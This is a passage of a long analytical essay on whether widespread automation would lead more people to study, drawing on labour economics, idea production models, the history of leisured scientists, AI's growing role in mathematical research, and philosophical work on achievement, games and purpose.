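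Colleges can also misjudge which skills to teach. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models schools that adopt AI because it helps them teach, without considering that it may lower the pay for the same skills. Programming, for example, is easier to learn with an AI tutor but less in demand because AI can do it. Peterson asked 20 educators which skills AI would help them teach, and these tended to be the skills that a separate index, generated by a language model, ranked as easiest to automate. The evidence is thin, but if he is right, colleges could expand the wrong courses for several years.

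### If a degree no longer raised pay

If robots did only manual work, the natural experiments would be a fair guide to at least the direction of the change in enrolment. More young people would stay in education, mostly on short, practical courses, and few older workers would join them.

The housing boom gives a rough estimate of how much enrolment might rise. A one standard deviation larger boom raised the expected earnings of young people without college by about 9 per cent, through higher wages and better chances of a job, and college attendance fell by one percentage point. The college premium did not grow, so the fall is a fairly good measure of how people respond to the wages they give up by studying. If expected earnings without college halved and the response stayed proportional, attendance among 18- to 25-year-olds would rise by about five points, from roughly 47 to 52 per cent.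 This extrapolates far beyond the changes that Charles and colleagues observed. The increase would be larger if graduates' work stayed scarce, because robots would then also make a degree more valuable. But the second coal bust suggests there could be almost no increase where colleges are distant and local jobs few.

These results do not apply to a world in which machines also do graduates' work. In every study, a qualification still led to better pay, and people chose courses accordingly. Students in robot-heavy areas turned to engineering and business, and teenagers in coal and shale country responded to what they would earn as adults. If the wage gap that kept them in school disappeared for good, the same evidence suggests many would leave.

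Lower opportunity cost cannot make up for this, because it only removes a reason against studying. In the invented example, full automation takes away 160 of costs and 300 of benefits. Only people who like studying, or who want the degree for its prestige, would then enrol. Nobody knows how many there are, because today's students have several motives that researchers cannot easily separate. The rise among recipients under 30 in the American cash trial was too uncertain to answer the question.

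How much students dislike studying can also change, because much of the dislike comes from examinations, deadlines and subjects they chose for the salary. Courses without these might attract people who would otherwise never consider a degree, though some students need deadlines to keep going.

Governments could also restore a financial reward for studying by offering grants on top of whatever income everyone received. In the example, the person who dislikes study by 20 would enrol for a grant of just over $5,000 a year for four years, while the person who dislikes it by 150 would want more than $37,500 a year. A rich automated economy could probably afford the smaller grant for everyone who asked for it, but voters might not support it, since those who paid for American high schools expected to get clerks and bookkeepers in return.

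## Whether more students would mean more research

Voters who funded student grants in an automated economy would not get clerks and bookkeepers in return, but they might get discoveries. The popular argument is that some of the new students would go on to do research, so humanity would know more. How much more would depend on how many of them were able and willing to do research, and on whether they would find anything that machines would not have found anyway.

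### What an extra researcher adds

Growth economists describe the output of research with a formula called the idea production function:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much of an extra researcher's effort produces something new. Economists usually put it below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race to make the same vaccine. A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ (phi) measures how that stock affects the search for more. If φ is positive, old ideas help, as calculus helped physicists. If it is negative, new ideas get harder to find because earlier researchers found the easy ones. δ (delta) covers everything else that affects research, such as the quality of instruments.

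If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers, L, multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, so the average researcher produces 16 per cent fewer ideas. Doubling the flow would take about two and a half times as many researchers.

How long the gain lasts depends on φ. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model in effect set φ to 1, so that more researchers would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that rich countries had been adding researchers for decades without growing faster.

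In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors compared the number of American researchers with productivity growth. (This is not the Bloom who modelled robots and graduates.) They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s that number rose 23-fold, while productivity growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Chipmakers came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

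The economy-wide figure depends on measuring growth in percentages. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. On that view, output per researcher has fallen less, but still steeply, because research effort has risen 23-fold while the yearly gain has stayed about the same.

In Bloom and Jones's figures, the number of researchers grew about three times as fast as productivity. If λ is 0.75, that implies a φ of about −1.25. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would then raise the flow of ideas by 68 per cent at first, but the advantage would shrink as the researchers used up the easier discoveries sooner. The stock of ideas would eventually be about 26 per cent larger than without the doubling. That gain is comparable to many years of ordinary growth, but repeating it would take another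 doubling. The gain would be worth more in countries with shrinking populations, which may struggle to keep up the number of researchers they have.

### Talent that goes unused

The best evidence that many more people could do this work comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that about 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1 per cent of families grew up to hold a patent, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 from the poorer half of families.

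Bell and colleagues used New York City school test results to check whether richer children became inventors more often simply because they were better at mathematics. Differences in scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Children who were excellent at mathematics rarely became inventors unless they also came from well-off families.

Exposure to inventors seems to matter a great deal. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and in the same technologies as their new neighbours. For girls, this was true only in fields where the local inventors included women. Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. With a λ of 0.75, that would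 make the flow of ideas 2.8 times as large.

This partly supports the popular argument, since the talent exists. But the obstacle in these data is growing up without knowing any inventors, and free time and cheap goods would not change that. Patents are also an imperfect measure because they leave out most pure science.

### How few people do research

American universities award about two million bachelor's degrees a year and fewer than 60,000 research doctorates. If new students went on to doctorates at the same rate, a million extra graduates would produce fewer than 30,000 people trained for research. That share might rise if nobody had to worry about pay, but it might fall because the extra students would be people who had not been keen enough to enrol before.

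Many doctoral students lose interest in an academic career. For *The declining interest in an academic career* (2017), Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann followed 854 American doctoral students in science and engineering. About 80 per cent began with an interest in academic work, and a quarter of the whole sample lost it entirely. The change came from students learning more about what the work was like and how good they were at it, rather than from a shortage of jobs.

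Research output is also very uneven. John Ioannidis and two colleagues (2014) found about 15 million people who had published at least one scientific paper between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 per cent of them had published every year, but that group had co-written 42 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of the most cited ones. This is partly because the head of a large laboratory is often named on every paper it produces. Even so, doubling the number of people who publish once would add much less research than doubling the number who publish every year.

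Volunteer projects give some idea of what people do when anyone can take part in research. On the website Zooniverse, members of the public classify galaxies or identify animals in photographs. Sauermann and Chiara Franzoni (2015) studied seven of its projects and found that about 100,000 volunteers gave almost 130,000 hours in the first six months. Most came once and did little, while a tenth of them did nearly 80 per cent of the work. The results were still useful. In 2007 a Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a glowing green cloud of gas in one of the galaxy pictures, and astronomers later studied it with the Hubble telescope.

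More researchers would also need more equipment and supervision, and the most sought-after mentors and largest instruments would stay scarce. Suppose equipment and supervision together count for 40 per cent of a research team's capacity and the number of people for 60 per cent. Doubling everything would raise the flow of ideas by 68 per cent, as before, but doubling only the number of people would raise it by 37 per cent. Robots could make ordinary equipment cheap, so supervision is probably the harder limit.

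### Scientists with private incomes

The leisured scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries lived much as everyone would in a post-scarcity economy, according to the popular argument. They had money without working for it, and servants did the manual work that robots would do.

Some people with independent wealth did important scientific work. Henry Cavendish, who inherited a fortune, identified hydrogen as a distinct gas in 1766 and measured the density of the Earth in 1798. The Earl of Rosse built the largest telescope in the world on his Irish estate and in 1845 saw that some nebulae were spirals. Charles Darwin never held a paid job and was able to spend eight years studying barnacles. That work made him a better biologist, but a modern funding body would be unlikely to pay for it.

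Published researchers were a tiny part of Britain's leisured class. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who compiled early social statistics, estimated in 1803 that about 27,000 families in England and Wales were titled, landed or living on private incomes. In 1830 the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that only about one fellow of the Royal Society in seven, or roughly a hundred people, had published in its journal. That is one published fellow for every 270 of Colquhoun's families, and many of the hundred were doctors, clergymen or professors who worked for a living. The comparison is rough and misses naturalists who published elsewhere. But it fits Russell's description of tens of thousands of fox-hunters better than the idea of a class devoted to learning, and it makes his guess that one person in a hundred would do something of public importance look generous.

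Custom partly explains why more people with leisure did not do research. Women of the same class had as much leisure as men, but the Royal Society did not admit them until 1945. A gentleman could also spend his life hunting without losing respect. The share of leisured people doing research would presumably be higher in a society that admired it more.

Research became a paid profession partly because private incomes were unreliable and most able people had none. Lord Rayleigh, a physicist with a laboratory in his country house, took a professorship at Cambridge in 1879 partly because a farming slump had cut the income from his land. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, could do his experiments on electricity only because the Royal Institution in London employed him.

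Salaries also came with duties to publish and usually to teach, which made the work useful to others. Cavendish never published many of his electrical discoveries, and other people had made them again by the time James Clerk Maxwell published his papers in 1879. From the 1820s Justus von Liebig trained groups of students in his chemistry laboratory at Giessen, and German dye companies later hired chemists in large numbers because a steady supply of trained people produced more than an occasional brilliant amateur. A basic income would give everyone Darwin's freedom from a job, but somebody would still have to organise the training, the laboratories and the publication.

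### AI's share of mathematical research

Since the summer of 2026, AI has done enough mathematical research to count alongside human researchers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI is not limited to finding counterexamples.

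Mathematical research by AI is also cheap. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A doctoral student costs far more than that per month and might spend years on one such problem.

Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share was 4 per cent in April. (A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before review.) In August, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie read all 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September and found that 35 per cent reported using AI for the mathematics itself. By late November,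 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

These counts used different methods, and some of the rise must come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI. But the counts probably understate how much AI is used. More than half of the papers De Bie read had no statement either way, and Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reported a large gap between use and disclosure in an analysis of 5.2 million papers from all fields. Acknowledged use is noticeably lower in biology than in mathematics. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model.

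If AI can do everything a mathematician does, the idea production function adds the work of people and machines together, as Korinek's formula for output does. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and AI does the work of another 9,000. Doubling the number of people raises the total from 10,000 to 11,000, which increases the flow of ideas by 7 per cent, compared with 68 per cent without AI. If every result still needs a person at some step, researchers are more like the inspectors in the bicycle town, and an extra person is worth more as the machines produce more.

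### Steps that still need a person

One such step may be choosing which questions to ask. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote that AI is using up the good open problems in a non-renewable way. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but solving nearly all of them would teach nobody anything. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists choosing the problem and creating concepts among the contributions that deserve human credit. It is unclear how long people will remain better than AI at choosing problems. The more serious difficulty for the popular argument is that judging which questions are fruitful takes years of experience, so this step offers little to most newcomers.

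Machines already do much of the checking. A mathematician can now have a proof translated into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page brief, and *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he held back the 250,000-page written draft because he considered it slop. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean that nobody has read through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its library certified it within a day.

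Lean can check that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. A careless translation can make a claim trivially true. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than two is true, because there are none. When OpenAI released its papers, 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs, and Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems. Amateurs can help with part of this work. McBurnett downloaded OpenAI's formal proofs and checked that they were consistent, though he admitted that he understood none of them.

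Outside mathematics, no proof checker like Lean can settle whether a paper is right. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) gives a promising argument to two or three other models and then reads it critically himself, because models make related mistakes and so their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is right. The number of papers is also growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv, the main server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, received 42,000 new papers in October. If two referees spent ten hours each on every paper, that month's submissions would take 840,000 hours to review, a month of full-time work for more than 5,000 people. When Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) appeared, the site that published it was running a series on this imbalance, in which AI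 makes papers easy to produce but they still take a lot of work to referee.

Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, so scientists have to oversee its work, disclose it and answer questions about it. Research would therefore still need people, but one scientist could take responsibility for a great deal of AI work.

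Experimental work is safer from automation for now, because robots cannot yet reliably handle unfamiliar objects and using AI to design an experiment does not make cell cultures grow faster. Extra people could therefore be useful in the lab for years. But pipetting, feeding mice and cleaning glassware are semi-skilled manual work, and the popular argument is based on the premise that robots do such work.

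The work left for people is understanding the proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who works on computer-checked proof at Imperial College London, said of the Riemann hypothesis after its proof, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett cites a lecture in which Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, until each result has the right proof, not just its first. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks this would lead to new research, because mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He adds that this reason for understanding the papers doesn't apply to anyone content to let AI understand and apply them too.

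András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), would keep the human ability to understand mathematics but would not leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Understanding suits a large number of students better than research does. The second person to discover an idea adds nothing to what humanity knows, which is why λ is below 1, but the millionth person to understand it through study gains as much as the first.

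### How beginners become experts

All these remaining jobs require expertise, which people have usually acquired by doing simpler jobs first. A junior lawyer reviews contracts, and a doctoral student works out examples and proves small lemmas. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms will give these tasks to AI as soon as it is cheaper, which removes the training that future checkers would have needed. The paper calls this the missing junior loop. Each firm saves money by making the switch, but together they cause a later shortage of experts that affects them all.

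In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

yearly change in expertise = k × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is a person's expertise, which fades at a rate d without use. E is time spent on formal education, W is time spent on routine tasks, and P is time spent on simulated practice. σ (sigma) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real practice. γ (gamma) is the weight of theory, which is high in theoretical physics and low in running a business, and k is a constant.

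For illustration, let k be 10, d be 0.1 and γ be 0.5, and keep education fixed at one unit. Expertise then settles at these levels:

| Routine tasks | Simulated practice (σ = 0.5) | Level of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 71 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 |

In the third row, more lectures would not help, because the model multiplies education by practice, and practice is zero. This assumption is surely too strong, since someone who has only read about surgery knows more than nothing. The paper also does not estimate γ. If γ were 0.9, cutting routine tasks to a quarter would lower expertise only to 87. Catalini and colleagues cite the fall in entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI as consistent with their theory, but that fall has other possible causes and is too recent to have produced a shortage of experts.

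Mathematicians describe something similar among their own students. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, says research skill comes from many hours spent on examples and on lemmas that turn out to be wrong. Now anyone can instead paste an open problem into an AI model and wait an hour or two. The modest open problems that supervisors used to give beginners are among the easiest for AI to solve. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), one mathematician said, "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

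Catalini and colleagues' remedy is the simulated practice in the last two rows, similar to pilots' training in simulators. They expect AI to supply it cheaply and fit it to each person, which could make training faster. But people training this way, unlike apprentices, would earn no wage and would need another source of income. A secure income would therefore help more directly here than anywhere else in research, because people could afford to practise for years without being useful to an employer. They could practise on problems that AI has already solved, since students have always learned by proving theorems that others had already proved.

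Students would have to learn while AI could give them the answer immediately. Doctoral students used to persist through wrong lemmas because they hoped for a publication and perhaps a job. Most online learners give up even though they have much less to endure, and few people in the cash experiments used their freedom to study. Teachers could set examinations without AI, as they already do for schoolchildren, but these would help only if people still wanted to pass them.

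## Whether achievement and purpose would survive

If a degree no longer led to a job, most people who took a hard exam would do so because they valued being able to pass it. Automation may threaten that motive too. Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, in March 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player he would no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that many people could come to feel the same about their work.

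### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm treat achievement as the good side of responsibility. We blame people for the harm they cause and praise them for the good, and four things affect how much praise they deserve:

- **The value of the result.** Einstein's theories count for more than a neatly stapled report.
- **The person's part in causing it.** This has to be substantial and not a matter of luck. A lottery winner did buy the ticket, but did not achieve the fortune.
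- **What it cost them.** The cost may be effort, time or attention. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but has paid for that with years of training.
- **Whether they chose to do it.** A man who gives away his money at gunpoint deserves less credit.

They weigh the four together, so a result can still be an achievement if it scores low on one. They also count some results that are neither good nor bad as achievements, such as Lee's titles, because winning them took unusual ability.

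Automation threatens the first three. When a robot makes a chair, the carpenter no longer helps make it. The carpenter may stay on to maintain the robot, but that only supports the work. When software plans a warehouse picker's route, the job takes less skill and thought. People who supervise machines keep the most room for achievement, but there are few such jobs, and even supervisors can take less credit when machines find their own methods. AlphaGo's designers could take credit for building it, but not for the moves that surprised them. If achievement is part of a good life, and most people find it in paid work, automation makes many lives worse even if nobody loses any income.

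Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that automation may remove some achievements, but objects that new ones may replace them and that Danaher and Nyholm do not show a net loss. He also doubts that following a route around a warehouse was ever much of an achievement. He thinks the main loss for workers who take orders from software is autonomy.

### If robots did only manual work

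Scripter's objection is strong if robots do only manual work. A bricklayer can point to a wall they built, and robots would take that away. Someone who packs boxes would lose much less. Mental work would still need people, so a former packer who trained as a geologist and found a town a safer water supply would do better on all four tests.

Few displaced workers make that kind of change. In Ohio, only about one in a hundred enrolled in college because of a mass layoff. School-leavers would probably gain opportunities for achievement, while a joiner of 55 might lose his main one. He could still make chairs at home, and some buyers would pay extra for them. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of Sticks, an American furniture company that finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork. But they concede that employers cannot invent such tasks out of kindness, so the number of these jobs depends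 on how many customers value work done by hand.

### If machines also did the research

A researcher's achievement depends on finding something that people did not know. If AI would have proved the same theorem a week later, the researcher has only given people the result a week sooner. This already happens in parts of mathematics.

Study differs because its result is the student's own understanding. A machine can prove a theorem and explain it, but the student still has to follow the proof. Study therefore still takes effort, and the student's effort still helps produce the result. It is uncertain whether that understanding has much value when machines and thousands of other people already have it.

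In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka offers a reason to think that knowledge is valuable no matter who discovered it. He gives each thing a person knows one unit of value, plus one for every other thing it explains. Someone who knows the number of grains of sand on seven beaches has seven units. If the seven items are instead a principle that explains two others, each of which explains two facts, they are worth 17 units: seven for the principle, which explains the other six, three for each of the middle two and one for each fact. Hurka says the model is artificial, but its total depends on how well the person's knowledge fits together, not on who discovered it. A student who understands natural selection as well as Darwin did has the same knowledge, though Darwin also has the achievement of discovering it.

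Many leading mathematicians also value understanding above discovery. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. When AI companies rush to announce solutions, nobody has yet picked out the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them.

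If the medallists are right, machines have not taken over the most important part of mathematics, which is understanding. The medallists are alarmed anyway, because students have usually gained that understanding by trying to solve problems themselves.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), which also reports that the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed many times. Some proofs by humans are already too long for any one person to absorb, and he thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what AI produces. Both sides have an interest in the debate, since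 Nguyen works for one of the companies the declaration is about and the medallists won their prizes largely for solving hard problems. The mathematicians Nguyen describes would already have learned to read difficult proofs, and he does not explain who would train their successors, which is the medallists' main worry.

Nor does valuing understanding help people like Lee, who wanted to be the best.

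### Difficulty for its own sake

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people could find achievement even where nothing useful depended on them. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but the rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because otherwise there would be no golf. Similarly, a mountain climber would refuse a ride in a helicopter (New Statesman, 2019). A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine isn't playing, because he would rather have the machine.

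Suits then imagined a utopia in which computers grant every wish. One bored inhabitant builds houses by hand because carpentry takes skill, although he could have them instantly. Another wants to make scientific discoveries, although the computers already hold all the answers, so he solves the problems without looking up the answers, as people do with a crossword. Suits concluded that everything people did there would be a game, and that playing games is therefore the ideal of existence.

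This reply is promising for study. Someone who works through a geometry book without turning to the solutions has accepted an unnecessary obstacle, and it does not matter that Euclid had already proved the theorems. Hurka thinks games have two kinds of value. Succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, and so is choosing an activity because it is difficult. He rejects Suits's stronger claim that playing games is the highest good, because he thinks many other activities have comparable value.

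Difficulty alone cannot be enough, however, since digging a ditch with a teaspoon is harder than using a spade but no more admirable. Danaher and Nyholm say that people cannot earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A good game needs rules that bring out skills worth having. *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (Yorke, 2018) treats the purpose of games as drawing out human abilities that nothing else would. Yorke reads Suits as saying that we should start designing such games now, but gives reasons to doubt that we can, such as that we may not know enough about human abilities or game design. Yorke has also questioned whether any set of games could hold off boredom in a world with nothing else to do, an objection that Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) reconstructs in detail.

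Suits saw another weakness himself. According to Research Outreach, his Grasshopper worries that most people think life is worth living only if they believe they are useful. The scientist in his utopia might give up if he learned that his work was no more useful than a crossword. Some people would happily study anyway, as the members of a Latin group for retired people probably do already, but the time diaries suggest that they are a small minority.

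### A life of games

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, predicts this life and recommends it. He argues that work is structurally bad because taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but when everyone does it the result is insecure employment, bosses with arbitrary power and very little time to imagine anything else. He admits that automation able to end work would also take over science and much of the relief of suffering. He therefore proposes that people withdraw into games, friendship and family life, and leave the rest to machines.

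Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must serve no larger purpose and its players must know this. Research that adds to human knowledge fails this condition, while learning a long-established proof seems to meet it. Study would therefore be part of Danaher's life of games only once people no longer needed it for anything else.

His best argument concerns craft. Chess masters and blacksmiths devote years to a skill, and he thinks this devotion is one of the best things in a human life. Money tends to distort it, for example by pushing a furniture-maker towards cheap mass production. People could concentrate on the craft if their living did not depend on it. Similarly, a student who needs high marks learns what the examiner wants and may avoid the most interesting question.

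Danaher also defends idleness, arguing that people who do nothing in particular at least live by their own choices. His other reply to fears of idleness has not held up well. He cited early experiments with basic income as evidence that people free from work invest in themselves and their families, but adults in the American trial that ended in 2023 mostly took their extra time as leisure. He can still defend that leisure, but his argument then gives no reason to expect much study.

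He also claims that people might have a duty to leave important work to machines, as they might have to stop driving if driverless cars were safer. That duty would apply where a clumsy human hinders the work, but not to someone who reads to a blind neighbour, or to an amateur historian of a village that no machine has been asked to study. He concedes that players would still compete for fame and status, so his world would keep some of the pressures he wants to escape.

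The games need not be physical. Danaher argues in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* that a life spent largely in virtual worlds can be meaningful. The usual objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that makes people lying in a tank feel they are climbing Everest. Hurka thinks such a life lacks any real connection between the person's goals and the world. But someone who wins an online strategy game knows it is a game and has really beaten an opponent who was trying to win.

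### Chess and Go since computers won

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by the mid-2000s no human could match the best programs. Chess has since become more popular. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025, though many of those accounts are hardly used. The boom owed a lot to the pandemic, to people streaming their games and to the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Still, knowing that a phone could beat them does not seem to have put many people off playing.

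Surveys in Japan counted more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s and about 2.5 million in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee, so most of the decline happened while people were still better than machines. Computers had little to do with either this decline or the growth of chess.

Standards have risen in both games because players study with the programs that overtook them. Minkyu Shin and three colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than new moves used to be. Some of the improvement must come from memorised openings, but the professionals did more than copy.

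But professionals had a strong reason to study, since they still earned prizes by beating one another. Audiences pay to watch people play, but nobody would pay to watch a person work through a tax return that software had already finished. Games also had little to lose from automation. Computers replaced Lee as the best player, but the result of a chess match was never useful to anyone else, whereas a medical researcher wants the disease cured.

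Chess gives amateurs evenly matched contests and quick results, which most courses lack. A website can find an opponent of equal strength within seconds, and the game is over in ten minutes, while algebra takes months to become rewarding. Courses could offer more contests and quicker results, though that would suit some subjects much better than others.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody's effort has any practical use, even outside paid work. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could edit knowledge straight into their brains. Students still play a causal part in their own understanding when AI only does the research, but they would lose that part if AI edited their brains. Nothing available in 2026 comes close to such editing, so this problem belongs to a much later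 stage than the one the popular argument describes.

Bostrom offers five defences against emptiness: pleasure, which needs no purpose; richness of experience; activities people enjoy for their own sake; artificial purposes; and "sociocultural entanglement". The Independent gives climbing Everest as an example of an artificial purpose, since nobody needs to do it. An example of entanglement is making a gift by hand for someone you love, because a machine-made gift would not mean the same thing.

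Each of them could give people a reason to study. Someone might learn astronomy because the night sky then looks more interesting, or bet a friend that they can learn Welsh by Christmas. A grandmother may want her grandson to learn her language himself, and would be less touched if he had it installed in his brain. He would have this reason to study even if brain editing were perfect, because she wants him to make the effort.

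This depends on her continuing to care about the difference. If everyone installed languages, asking a child to spend five years learning one might seem odd. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book, says that much of the book rests on social interaction as a source of purpose. It objects that Bostrom's questions reflect the values of present-day academics in rich Western countries, and that he pays too little attention to Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complained that the book surveys all the possible answers instead of making predictions. This is a fair complaint for anyone who wants to know how many people would study, because Bostrom shows that reasons to study would remain but not that they would motivate many people.

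### Study that might still be useful

Suits and Danaher assume that study would become useless and look for other reasons to do it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, disputes the assumption. Yao, who works at the University of Edinburgh, supposes that AI carries out every task perfectly once people have specified the goal, but has no authority to choose the goals. People would then need what Yao calls post-instrumental learning, which maintains five capacities. Suppose that a city council uses AI to allocate its flats:

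- **Setting ends.** Residents have to decide whether the flats should go to those who have waited longest or to those in the worst housing. A perfect system can follow either rule.
- **Giving reasons.** An official must be able to tell a family why it came fortieth, in terms that the family can check.
- **Contesting decisions.** The family needs to know how to challenge the data or the assumptions, and someone has to have the power to act on the complaint.
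- **Refusing and revising.** The council must be able to stop using the system and still house people.
- **Participating.** Officials and residents have to keep making such judgements together, because that is how new people learn to make them.

Yao calls the loss of these abilities capacity dissolution and warns that it can look like progress. The letters to tenants get clearer and the decisions get faster, while fewer people can explain or correct them. A student who prevents this makes a real contribution to a valuable result, so the achievement gap does not apply.

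Yao's argument is conceptual and presents no measurements. It also partly assumes its conclusion, because it defines the AI as having no authority over aims. If people hand over that authority, as Musk expects when he says that AI will eventually be in charge, the five capacities lose most of their use. They also may not require much formal study. Yao says that no society can expect everyone to master every technical detail, and that the capacities should exist among affected people, professionals and the wider public. A tenant, for example, may need a sensible adviser and some practice at public meetings more than a degree in statistics.

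### What a job provides besides pay

Jobs give people more than money, even people who wouldn't call anything they have done an achievement. Marie Jahoda, who had seen the unemployed of Marienthal stop reading although they had plenty of time, later listed five benefits of employment besides pay, which she thought it provided whether or not anyone intended it to. Study could replace some of them more easily than others.

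| Benefit | Could study provide it? |
|---|---|
| A structure for the day | Yes, if classes meet at fixed times |
| Contact with people outside the family | In a class, but hardly from recorded lectures |
| A part in a shared purpose | Less easily, since one student's progress rarely depends on another's |
| Status and identity | For young full-time students now, and for adults if enough of them did it |
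| Regular activity | Yes, though nobody would insist on it |

A few hours of work a week may be enough to provide these benefits. Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues (2019) followed about 70,000 British adults and found that people who moved from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week were considerably less likely to have mental health problems. Longer hours brought no further improvement. This fits Keynes's idea of sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts. However, people who found a small job may already have been recovering, so the job may not explain all of the improvement.

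Status depends on what everyone else is doing. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else about their days changed. They were no longer expected to have a job. If most people had no job, unemployment might lose much of its shame, and part of what Jahoda saw in Marienthal would not recur.

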